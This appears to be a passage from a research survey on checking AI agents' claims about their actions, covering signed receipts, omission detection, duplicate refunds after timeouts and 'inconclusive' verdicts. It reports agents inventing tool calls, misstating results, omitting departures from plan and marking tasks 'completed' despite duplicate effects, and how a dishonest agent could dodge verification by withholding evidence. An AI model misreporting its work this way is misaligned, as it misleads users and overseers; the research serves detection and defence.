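The model labels each claim in its answer with a receipt identifier and a type, such as direct tool output, inference or absence of results. The runtime then checks the receipt's signature and compares the claim with the receipt. For example, a claim that "no emails were found" fails if the receipt records three results. Models added the labels in 85–92% of responses, and Basu's system treats any response without them as having no evidence.

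### Detection rates and costs

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. The best alternative, a small classifier that uses only features of the response, caught 68% and wrongly flagged 10%.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
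| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These figures are not quite consistent. Each type of error appears equally often, so the six rates should average 91%, but they average 87%. The system also missed almost 6% of the invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up a missing receipt should always fail. It may sometimes have failed to recognize that a sentence referred to a tool call.

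The check adds about 12 milliseconds to a response. Basu contrasts this with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output but take minutes per query. Such a proof wouldn't help the airline customer anyway, because a model can run as designed and still produce a false sentence.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, and a related system did much worse outside its benchmark. The system in *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses small language models to find claims of completed actions in an agent's message, then matches them to signed receipts. It was right on 93.2% of 250 benchmark cases, with false alarms on 10% of the acceptable messages. On 60 messages from agents using live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported messages but also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable ones (38%). Six of these false alarms involved tools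 whose names it didn't recognize, and the other seven were honest reports of failure in the form "attempted X, but failed". Maxwell considers false alarms a minor problem because each one leads to only one retry, but an agent that has to rewrite its message whenever it admits a failure may stop admitting failures.

### Who signs the receipt

Basu's receipts protect the operator, the company that runs the agent, against its own model. They give an outsider much less protection because the operator holds the key and could sign a receipt for a refund that never happened. An outsider can't check the signature without that key, and anyone who has the key can also forge receipts.

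Public-key signatures solve the second problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes signing as attaching a mark that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. The same report notes that a company's signature on its own agent's record shows only that the company committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. This can still be useful in a dispute, since the company can't later deny having issued the record.

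Maxwell's system uses public-key signatures and keeps the signing key in a separate program, a proxy that sits between the agent and its tools. A hijacked agent can't reach the key if the operator sets up the proxy properly. But the operator controls the proxy, so the reader still has to trust the operator.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The agent presents an authorization token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a short receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log. The owner later looks up the token's receipts, checks their signatures,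 and decrypts them. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without stealing the service's key.

| Who signs | Who could still issue a false receipt | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime (Basu) | The operator | A change to the harness |
| A separate proxy (Maxwell) | The operator | Every tool call must go through the proxy |
| The receiving service (Figuera) | The service | Each service must agree to issue receipts |

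Sello receipts take negligible computing time. Creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to the log. Getting services to cooperate is difficult. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the protocol in 2026 and that none had a reason to, though regulation or payment companies might change that.

If the airline runs both the agent and the booking database, a receipt signed by the database doesn't give the customer evidence independent of the airline, whereas a receipt from the payment company would. But Sello encrypts receipts to the agent's owner, here the airline, so the customer would see the payment company's receipt only if the airline passed it on.

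### A call and its reply are not the effect

Even a genuine receipt shows only that someone made a call and got a reply. Maxwell notes that if a faulty or malicious server falsely returns "ok", the receipt will be false but validly signed. The forged confirmations that Yin and colleagues sent to web agents would also have passed. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims in the highest trust category were correct, and in most of the others, the tool itself had returned wrong data.

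Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give an exact condition for when evidence is enough. Let φ(τ) be the evidence that a run τ leaves behind, and let c(τ) be whether a claim about that run is true. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for any two possible runs τ₁ and τ₂,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

A claim can be checked against logs and receipts only if runs where it is true always leave different evidence from runs where it is false. Suppose the payment service replies "pending" in two runs, and the customer's bank later accepts the money in one and returns it in the other. The receipts are identical, so they can support "the payment service accepted the request" but not "the money is in your account".

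Zhu and Chang applied the condition to 12 kinds of claim about a simulated market, such as how much a buyer gained from a deal. Ordinary signed receipts left out necessary information, such as the buyer's private valuation, so they were not sufficient for any of the claims. Custom receipts, together with a signed plan of the experiment, were sufficient for all 12, but only because the researchers had chosen the receipts' fields to support those claims.

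### Actions that nobody logged

Suppose the agent reports that it issued only one refund. A genuine receipt for a second refund would disprove the report, but receipts for other actions cannot prove it, because the agent could have issued another refund that left no receipt.

Developers often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it. Editing or removing an old entry breaks the chain, if someone outside holds a copy of a later fingerprint. The chain stays intact if an action was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

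Developers can narrow the gap by blocking each action until its record is safely stored. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies this design, which works only for actions that pass through the checkpoint. Maxwell's proxy has the same weakness, because an agent that can also run commands directly on the computer can bypass it.

It also helps to know in advance which records should exist. Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned transactions before running them. When they withheld one of the final receipts, their verifier reported that it could not confirm the set was complete. Such a list can't be drawn up beforehand for a customer-service agent, because the tool calls it needs depend on the conversation.

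The end state can reveal actions that the logs missed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) estimates how many are missing by comparing several incomplete records, as biologists estimate an animal population's size from repeated catches. With only two activity logs, the estimated range contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. The method also needed a record of the end state.

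### True sentences that mislead

A report can also pass every check and still mislead, because checking its sentences doesn't reveal what the agent left out. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review experiment, for example, many reports didn't mention the skipped files.

Reports inevitably omit some actions. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median agent took 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. A model given only the report predicted which types of action the agent had taken with an average F1 score of just 0.20.

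The omissions may also follow a pattern. When an agent kept to its original plan, the sequence of actions implied by its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead, so a reader would be least likely to learn about the largest departures. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't take this pattern as evidence of intent, and it doesn't show that the reported outcomes were wrong.

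To catch omissions, a checker also has to go through the log and check whether the report mentions each action that matters to the user. Suppose an agent refunds $686 and also cancels the customer's return flight. The report "I have issued your refund" is true and supported by a genuine receipt, but it leaves out the cancellation, which the customer needs to know about.

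## Actions whose result is unknown after a timeout

Logs and receipts are less useful when a tool doesn't reply. Suppose the airline agent requests the $686 refund, but the harness receives no reply within 30 seconds, so it returns "timeout" to the model. This is an indeterminate outcome, meaning the action may or may not have taken effect and the agent can't yet tell which.

### Three worlds that look the same

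The timeout fits at least three situations:

- The request never arrived, so there is no refund.
- The service issued the refund, but the network lost the reply.
- The request is still in progress, and the service will issue the refund in 90 seconds.

| World | A read straight after the timeout | Sending the request again | Telling the customer it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | No refund | One refund | True |
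| Carried out, reply lost | The refund, if the read is up to date | Two refunds | False |
| Still in progress | No refund | Two refunds, once the original goes through | False 90 seconds later |

Some services limit the damage by refusing to refund the same payment twice. That may not help if the $686 is only part of what the customer paid, because the rest of the payment could cover a second refund.

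However well an agent reasons, it can't tell from a timeout alone whether its request took effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran agents in pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether a timed-out request had taken effect. The agents' first action after the timeout matched in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% when Li ran the same world twice, so the agents had evidently not picked up any hidden clue.

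### The two generals problem

A classical result shows why extra confirmation messages don't remove the uncertainty. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A would have to acknowledge it in turn, and so on without end.

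*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves by induction that no number of messages is enough for two generals to coordinate an attack if messages can be lost. Zero messages can't be enough, because the second general would not know about the plan. Suppose *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it didn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary and *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

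The generals need common knowledge, which means both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge.

A refund needs much less than this. The service has to issue it once, and the agent has to find out eventually, which is possible if some later message gets through. But the service can't be sure that the agent received its reply and won't ask again, so it has to remember old requests for some time.

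### Four failure types

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways a tool's response can give a wrong or incomplete picture of the system.

| Failure type | Refund example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The service issues the refund, but the harness stops waiting before the reply arrives | The agent issues a second refund |
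| Delayed visibility | The refund exists, but the agent reads a copy of the database that doesn't show it yet | The agent concludes that nothing happened and tries again |
| Partial success | The service refunds one of two tickets and returns "success" | The agent reports both refunds |
| Stale conflict | A staff member changes the booking after the agent has read it, so the service rejects the request | The agent repeats the request with old data |

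These failures can occur together. For example, after a timeout, an agent may check for the refund but read an outdated copy of the database. To detect partial success, the agent must check every postcondition, since finding one refund record doesn't show that both tickets were refunded.

### A safe procedure

1. **Record the intent.** Before sending anything, the harness saves the booking, amount, card and a unique identifier for this refund, and marks it as in progress. If the agent crashes, its replacement will know that a refund may exist.
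2. **Send the request with an idempotency key.** This is an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result and doesn't issue another refund.
3. **Reconcile after an interruption.** The agent or harness reads the target system to learn whether the action took effect.
4. **Allow for the read delay.** If new refunds take up to two minutes to appear in a search, an empty result before then proves little. The two minutes run from when the service issues the refund, which may be well after the timeout.
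5. **Retry only with a guarantee or proof.** Either the service must guarantee that a repeat with the same key is harmless, or there must be proof that the original request ended without effect.
6. **Otherwise, report the action as uncertain.** The agent tells the user what it sent and what it checked, or asks a person to investigate.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, state the condition in step 5 formally. Let *W* be the set of worlds consistent with what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees. A retry is justified if

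*P* ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*: (*T*(*w*) ∧ *E*(*w*))

Here *P* means that the chosen key makes the repeat harmless, *T*(*w*) means that the original attempt has ended in world *w*, and *E*(*w*) means that it had no effect there. If the request times out and a read from a database that may lag returns nothing, all three worlds from the refund example remain in *W*. *T* is false in the world where the request is still in progress, and *E* is false in the world where the service has already issued the refund, so only *P* can justify a retry.

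The key must identify one intended action. A new key for every attempt gives no protection, while a key computed only from the booking and amount could block a second, legitimate refund of $686. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues include a time period in the calculation, which allows a later refund. However, an agent that restarts and recalculates the key might get a different one, so saving the key in step 1 is safer.

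Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeat as a new request. Stripe also returns an error if the same key arrives with different details. Chargebee, a billing company, recognizes repeats for only 30 minutes. An agent that resumes a job the next morning may need to check whether the first request went through before it sends another.

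### Checking before a retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested part of this procedure in a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waits and checks whether the action took effect. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the wrapper resends the request, with the same key, only if the result is false.

The agent used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite to activate customer accounts or record invoices in a simulation. The experiment had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate effect from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. It also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%.

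The comparison is biased toward the wrapper because the baseline agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test at the medium fault level, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, succeeding in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the wrapper and 58% for the baseline. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking.

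The wrapper is less suitable for reporting outcomes. If the check still returns unknown after the last attempt, the published algorithm returns "failure". An agent that passed on this result would tell the customer that the refund had failed when it might have gone through.

### When a check cannot settle the matter

Li studied the problem in a much larger experiment, with 25,930 runs using nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li injected twelve kinds of fault and used a record of every effect to count duplicates, including those the agent later reversed.

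When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before resending the request. When the original request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again. They also produced duplicates in 74% of runs where the network delivered one request twice, since the agent then receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

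Li proves that careful checking can't solve the in-progress case by itself. Suppose an agent without idempotency keys always gets the refund issued within *T* of the timeout when the original request never arrived. It must then send a second request within *T*. If the original request is instead merely slow, and takes longer than *T* plus the read delay, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen had the request never arrived. It therefore retries, and the customer receives two refunds.

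An agent could wait if it knew how long a request can stay in progress. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a rule based on a 120-second limit completed the task without duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait raised the success rate to only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When the harness automatically attached a key to every write, the success rate was 94% and the average run took 1.5 simulated minutes.

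In the original setup, few services accepted keys. Li then changed the services so that every write that could cause duplicates accepted one. Four models produced duplicates at these rates:

| Fault | Few services accept keys | All such writes accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the action took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Batch partly completed | 25% | 0% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
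| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was in progress caused a duplicate.

Reliability rules in the prompt helped much less. Li told the models that a timeout doesn't mean failure, and that they should check before repeating an action, allow for read delays, reuse keys, and either escalate an irreversible action they couldn't confirm or report it as uncertain. The share of runs completed without duplicates rose from 59% to 67% for mai-code-1.1-flash, the weakest of the four models, and from 74% to 77% for gemini-3.8-flash. It hardly changed for claude-opus-5.5 (77% both times) or gpt-6-sol (79% to 78%). The stronger models already checked before retrying, and the rules could not make a slow request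 visible to those checks.

The rules may have had little effect partly because every task already asked the agent to do each action exactly once. In a separate test with six models, removing that instruction raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, with most of the increase coming from the weaker models.

The six strongest models produced fewer duplicates when the service gave them no way to check (13%) than when it did (28–31%). Without a way to check, they asked the simulated human operator for help in 87% of runs. This operator could see what had happened and answered within 15 simulated minutes, so the advantage might be smaller with real staff.

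Agents rarely disclosed the errors in their final reports. They marked the task "completed" in 90% of the 1,279 runs that contained a duplicate. In 80%, they also left the list of operations with uncertain outcomes empty, so a customer charged twice would have had no warning from the agent.

### Scoring the decision as well as the result

An unjustified retry can turn out well by luck. RetryBench therefore takes one decision from a model after a timeout and replays it in every hidden state consistent with the information the model had. The three states are the same as in the refund example, except that the latest read doesn't show the completed action.

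| Decision | Never carried out | Still in progress | Carried out, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | One effect | One effect | One effect |
| Retry with another key | One effect | Two effects | Two effects |
| Leave the outcome unresolved | No effect | One effect | One effect |

Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 model decisions on four software tasks, such as creating an issue or publishing a release. In one experiment, they gave the models the original key and told them that only this key would prevent a duplicate. Some prompts also included a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

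Of Luna's other 30 decisions with the "recovery key", 19 left the outcome unresolved and 11 retried with the wrong key. Replaying those 11 retries in each of three worlds produced 11 correct results and 22 duplicates. A test that included only the world where the request had never run would have scored all 11 as successes.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 had no key and only an unreliable lookup. They chose to retry in 56–99% of decisions, depending on the model and the order of the options, and did so 17–27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. None of these retries met the condition in step 5, but Liu and colleagues don't count them as errors, because the prompt didn't explain that the lookup could miss a refund.

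An agent that correctly leaves an outcome unresolved at one step can still resend the request later in the task. In a supporting test, gpt-5.6-sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in Li's longer tasks, a model with the same name duplicated 65% of requests that were still in progress. The tasks and settings differed between the two tests.

### Preventing duplicates and knowing what happened

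A customer who is owed a $686 refund wants to receive it only once and to know whether it has been issued. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows that a system can prevent a second refund and still be unable to tell the customer whether the first was issued.

Xu replayed 96 saved model responses through different versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, and deliberately caused crashes and other faults. The full version kept a record of each action, sent keys that the target system honored, and reconciled after a crash. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 crash and replay trials on each platform, the full version never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 of them.

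Xu then switched off only the reconciliation. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the software crashed after the action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Its record still listed the action as unfinished, and it neither resent the request nor checked the target system. With reconciliation on, it resolved all 100 trials.

Xu found a similar pattern in a later set of trials that dropped or delayed the reply. The full version repeated no effects in 100 trials, while the simpler versions repeated them in 66. In the other 34 trials, the request was for a status change that the target allowed only from the original status, so the target rejected the second request.

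An agent can also learn the outcome by resending the request with the same key until the service answers. The key prevents a second refund, and the service returns the original result, which confirms that the first refund exists. If the service stays down all day, the key still prevents a duplicate, but the agent has no evidence for the claim "your refund has gone through".

The version with all of Xu's precautions handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. When Xu prevented the full version from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Those actions could already have taken effect, so a cautious system may report uncertainty about work that is done.

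### What the interface has to supply

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains why a better model can't always compensate for a poor tool. If two situations look identical to the agent and no single action is safe in both, the agent can only guess. The tool's designer can add a way to tell the situations apart, such as a status lookup, or make one action safe in both, as an idempotency key does.

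Wang tested both remedies with three models. Tools with keys and related safeguards reduced duplicates after a lost reply by 56.9 percentage points. In a separate test, where tools sometimes reported the wrong result, giving agents a way to check the real state reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid incorrect claims.

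An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the service honors it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks in which the reply was lost after the action had taken effect. Blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching a key to every write reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services honored keys. Those three produced no duplicates when the agent sent keys.

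Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that describes each tool to the model. A service can use MCP to mark a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint. Li proposes that the standard include an idempotency key for every write that is unsafe to repeat, a status lookup for every write, and published limits on how long a request can stay in progress and how long its effect can take to become visible. An agent can't work out these limits from a timeout.

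Wang notes that the July 2026 version of MCP lets an agent look up the status of a long-running task after losing its connection. But a general standard can't specify whether issuing a particular refund twice is harmless, or what evidence shows that the refund was issued. For older systems, developers may have to write these rules themselves.

The harness can help by attaching one key to each intended action and reusing it for every retry. But common client software retries automatically after a timeout without notifying the model, which in Li's tests reduced the share of runs completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. Another layer sent the model a notice that the layer would check before any repeat. With this layer, gpt-6-sol asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, when a request was still in progress, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

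## Classifying outcomes that cannot be verified

After a timeout, a later read can often establish what happened, but sometimes a checker has read everything it can and the evidence still neither confirms nor refutes the agent's claim. A checker that can answer only yes or no must then guess. Passing the $686 refund would endorse an unconfirmed claim, while failing it may lead a staff member to issue a second refund to a customer who already has the money.

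*When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that should not have been recorded as a simple "pass". The test required a payment terminal's final screen to show a QR code. The software checked only that the terminal had taken a screenshot, and the screenshot showed a menu with no QR code. The saved record listed the original status as "blocked" and included a request for human review, but the final status was "pass", so a count of passes would have included this test.

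### Why the evidence runs out

| Reason | Refund example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the state | The checker can't read the customer's bank account | A statement from the customer or the bank |
| Evidence not recorded | The log omits the payment service's reply | The service's own records, if it kept any |
| Conflicting evidence | The payment service lists the refund, but the airline's database doesn't | Learning which record is out of date |
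| Effect still pending | The refund's status is "pending" | Another check later |
| Vague success condition | The customer asked the agent to "sort out" the fare | A more exact condition, agreed with the customer |
| Checker crashed | The program lost its connection before reading the database | Running the check again |

These cases need different responses, so a checker should record the reason along with the verdict. A crashed check provides no evidence about the agent, and someone can repeat it. A pending effect needs to be checked again later. Liu and colleagues examined one set of payment tests in which all four calls returned a successful response, but two of the orders were still waiting for the buyer to pay. They would not call those orders failures without a deadline and a later observation.

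Missing records are harder to fix. The archive of those tests didn't contain the outgoing payment requests, so nobody could independently confirm that a payment had used the code the test received. A new query could show an order's current state but couldn't recover the missing payment request.

A record can also look like evidence for a claim but belong to a different action. In a simulation with 2,304 claims about payments, Liu and colleagues reused identifiers so that several records could appear to fit the same payment. When they gave gpt-5.6-sol all the records and the matching rules, it passed 160 of the 1,532 claims that should not have passed. That number fell to five when they also supplied matches computed by a program. If a checker can't determine which of several conflicting records belongs to a claim, it should leave the outcome unresolved.

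### Older verdicts with a third value

Engineers who test communication protocols have long used a third verdict besides pass and fail. It is called "inconclusive" in TTCN-3, a standard language for writing such tests. *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, a shared code library from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets the verdict to inconclusive after a timeout, fail after an error, and pass otherwise.

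In runtime verification, a program compares a running system's events with a formal rule. Suppose the rule is that every refund request gets a reply within a day. If an hour has passed without a reply, the system has neither kept nor broken the rule. Lost or delayed events create the same difficulty, and some methods handle it by using a third truth value in addition to true and false. Liu and colleagues base their treatment of missing evidence on this work.

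Jepsen, which tests distributed databases by deliberately causing faults, records the result of each operation as "ok", "fail" or "info". An "ok" operation must have taken effect, a "fail" operation must have had no effect, and an "info" operation may have done either. Jepsen treats an operation of unknown outcome as overlapping with every later operation, because it could still take effect. Its definition of "fail" is much stricter than the everyday one, and by that definition an error message alone is not enough to record a refund as failed.

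### How current schemes reach a verdict

Recent verifiers differ in what they require before they give a definite answer. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks numerical answers from financial agents. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) defines a format for messages between agents in which each claim can carry evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks finished runs, mainly on command-line tasks. Liu and colleagues' cross-device study covers physical tests with phones and payment terminals.

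| Scheme | What a positive verdict needs | What a negative verdict needs | Verdict when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinVerify | Every applicable check passes | One proven violation | Abstain |
| PCM | A matching record that the agent did not write | A malformed claim, or attached evidence that is invalid or doesn't support it | Unproven |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Every condition holds, with some evidence from the final state | Conclusive evidence against a mandatory condition | Partial or unverified |
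| Cross-device study | Evidence from the right device and attempt that the condition holds | Such evidence that it doesn't hold | Uncertain, or a label for what went wrong |

FinVerify uses fixed rules to choose which checks apply to an answer, such as whether its figures come from the right period. It rejects an answer with a proven violation even if other evidence is missing. For example, it rejected an answer of $8,946 million for Texas Instruments' current assets because the answer left out $4,804 million of inventory that the company's own formula included.

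Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on 357 answers from financial agents, of which 190 were wrong. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while a simple model judge accepted 120. However, FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33, while the judge accepted 155. Overall, FinVerify reached a verdict on 81.2% of the answers. On 600 questions about company filings, where it could compare answers with filed data, it reached a verdict in 99.3% of cases, accepting one wrong answer and rejecting 17 correct ones. In both tests, the judge lacked some of the evidence FinVerify had, so FinVerify's rules alone may not explain the difference.

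**PCM.** Claims are failed, unproven or proven. The receiving program applies four rules in order:

1. If the claim is malformed, it is failed.
2. If it is well formed but has no evidence, it is unproven.
3. If the evidence is invalid, for instance because someone altered a record, the claim is failed.
4. Otherwise, the claim is proven if a record that the agent did not write establishes it. It is unproven if only the agent's own report supports it or the evidence is too weak, and failed if no record supports it.

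A claim that the tests passed under the command `pytest || true` is malformed because the command reports success even when they fail. Even a genuine record of that command would not show whether the tests passed. The first rule applies whether or not evidence is attached. Otherwise, a sender could turn a failed claim into an unproven one by leaving out the evidence.

PCM rejects a message if any claim in it fails, and labels it "accept-unproven" if no claim fails but at least one remains unproven. Of 712 false messages, it rejected 626, marked 76 unproven and accepted ten. All ten cited genuine but outdated evidence, such as a test suite that had passed before a code change broke it. Of 83 honest messages, PCM accepted 69, marked 12 unproven and rejected two. It reached a definite verdict on 89% of the false messages and 86% of the honest ones. Ghosh made most of the false messages by altering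 genuine ones, so the mix of lies may not resemble what real agents would send.

Agent-as-a-Verifier splits a run into claims and lists the conditions for each. A check can find that a condition holds or is refuted. It can also be unavailable, meaning the saved environment doesn't allow it, or failed, meaning it did not finish. A claim is refuted if conclusive evidence contradicts a mandatory condition, and verified if every condition holds. It is partial if some checks are unavailable and the remaining conditions hold. In other cases, such as when a check crashes, the claim is unverified.

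An intermediate claim then takes the weakest status among its own and those of the claims it depends on:

status(*c*) = min(own status of *c*, status of each claim that *c* depends on)

From weakest to strongest, the classifications are refuted, unverified, partial, and verified. Suppose "the customer qualifies for a refund" depends on "the airline cancelled the flight". If the cancellation is unverified, the eligibility claim can't be classified as verified, even if its own checks pass.

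This rule doesn't apply to the final outcome. Its conditions come from the task and the starting state, so a bad reason for a refund doesn't make the agent fail if the refund meets those conditions. If all the evidence for the outcome comes from the log, the outcome stays unverified. If some of the evidence is limited, for example because the checker read code without running it, the verdict is "supported" rather than "verified".

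Vague conditions get a separate test. A model searches for a counterexample, which is a situation where every condition holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a condition fails. The claim stays unverified if a counterexample still applies after the last round of revisions.

Sun and colleagues used these verdicts to choose among five runs of each task. For 30 of the 36 tasks with both good and bad runs, the top-ranked runs included a good one, compared with 24 when the same model scored transcripts. Ties counted as successes if any tied run was good, which may favor a system with only five verdicts. Certifying one run took tens of minutes.

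The verdicts still depend on the model that writes and runs the checks. One task asked for the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. GPT-5.6 Luna treated the agent's incorrect ranking as fact and verified the result, while GPT-5.6 Terra confirmed only what the log recorded and returned "partial". On another run of the task, Luna refuted a correct result because it treated the absence of the software's version number from the logged output as proof of failure.

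The six cross-device labels are pass, fail, device blocked, environment blocked, agent failure and uncertain. They separate a condition that doesn't hold from a test that couldn't run properly, but a single label can't record both a blocked device and uncertain evidence. On 80 claims from 40 physical tests, the verifier passed all 27 claims that deserved it and wrongly passed three of the other 53. It also labelled all seven uncertain claims correctly. It was 100% accurate on the 20 claims from the payment tests, but only one was a true pass and the rest were blocked or uncertain, so this result is little evidence that it can recognize completed payments. A model given the full written rules did about as well, with two wrong passes.

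### The refund under two schemes

Suppose the agent reports a $686 refund to the customer's card. Agent-as-a-Verifier could turn this into two mandatory conditions: the log shows a suitable refund request, and the database contains the refund. PCM's four claim types cover tests, network connections, file writes and human approvals, but not refunds, so the last column applies PCM's general rules to the refund claim.

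| Situation | Agent-as-a-Verifier | PCM's general rules |
|---|---|---|
| The database contains no refund, and the agent attaches no evidence | Refuted | Unproven |
| The database contains the refund, and the agent attaches the payment service's signed record | Verified | Proven |
| The agent's own log shows a successful request, but the checker can't read the database | Partial | Unproven |
| The database check crashes | Unverified | Depends only on the attached evidence |
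| The refund record reads "pending" | Refuted, if the condition requires a completed refund | Unproven |

The first row is the airline example. Agent-as-a-Verifier exposes the false claim by reading the database. Under PCM, the receiver has only what the agent sends, so it can't tell whether the refund wasn't issued or only the receipt is missing.

PCM handles the pending refund better than Agent-as-a-Verifier, which has no status for an effect that hasn't happened yet. Agent-as-a-Verifier would mark the claim of a refund as refuted, even though the refund may complete tomorrow. The tester could avoid this by requiring only that the payment service has accepted the refund.

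### How unresolved cases change the headline rate

The treatment of unresolved cases can matter more than the choice of verifier. If *a* of *n* cases are confirmed errors and *u* are unresolved, the true error rate lies between

*a* / *n* and (*a* + *u*) / *n*

The gap between the bounds is the unresolved share, *u* / *n*.

Of the 1,730 failed customer-service runs that Advani studied, 616 were false successes and 361 were ambiguous. If no ambiguous run was a false success, the false-success rate is 35.6%. If all of them were, it is 977 out of 1,730, or 56.5%. Dropping the ambiguous runs gives 45.0%, but this assumes that false successes are as common among the ambiguous runs as among the others.

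Bounds can still settle some comparisons. The rate was between 45% and 62% for airline tasks, 47% and 72% for retail, and 3% and 21% for telecom. Telecom therefore had the lowest rate however the ambiguous messages are classified. The airline and retail ranges overlap, so either rate could be higher. The bounds hold only if the definite labels are correct, and human annotators disagreed with 8.5% of those they checked.

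The way abstentions are counted can reverse a ranking. On the 357 financial answers, FinVerify was right in 70.3% of the cases it decided, and the model judge was right in 62.9% of those it decided. Of all 357 answers, FinVerify decided 57.1% correctly and the judge 62.7%. The first comparison leaves out the work that abstentions create for people, and the second counts an abstention the same as an error.

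Anyone publishing an error rate should therefore give both bounds and the unresolved share, preferably broken down by reason. For example, "Between 35.6% and 56.5% of failures were false successes, with 20.9% unresolved" lets readers see how much the rate depends on the unclear cases, which a single figure would not.

### Abstaining to avoid a verdict

An "unverified" label may encourage agents and checkers to avoid definite answers. A checker that never passes anything makes no false passes, which Liu and colleagues call "trivially safe". A dishonest agent would do better to omit evidence than to alter it, because PCM fails a well-formed lie with altered evidence but treats the same lie with no evidence as only unproven. The name "accept-unproven" adds to the risk, since a hurried developer could treat it as acceptance. Ghosh partly addresses this with a strict mode, in which the receiver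 rejects a message unless every type of claim it requires is proven.

Abstaining is also of little use if the checker isn't more likely to abstain on wrong answers than on correct ones. FinVerify abstained on 67 of the financial agents' answers, of which 34 were wrong and 33 were correct. The proportion of wrong answers was almost the same in the whole set, so the abstentions didn't single out the likely errors.

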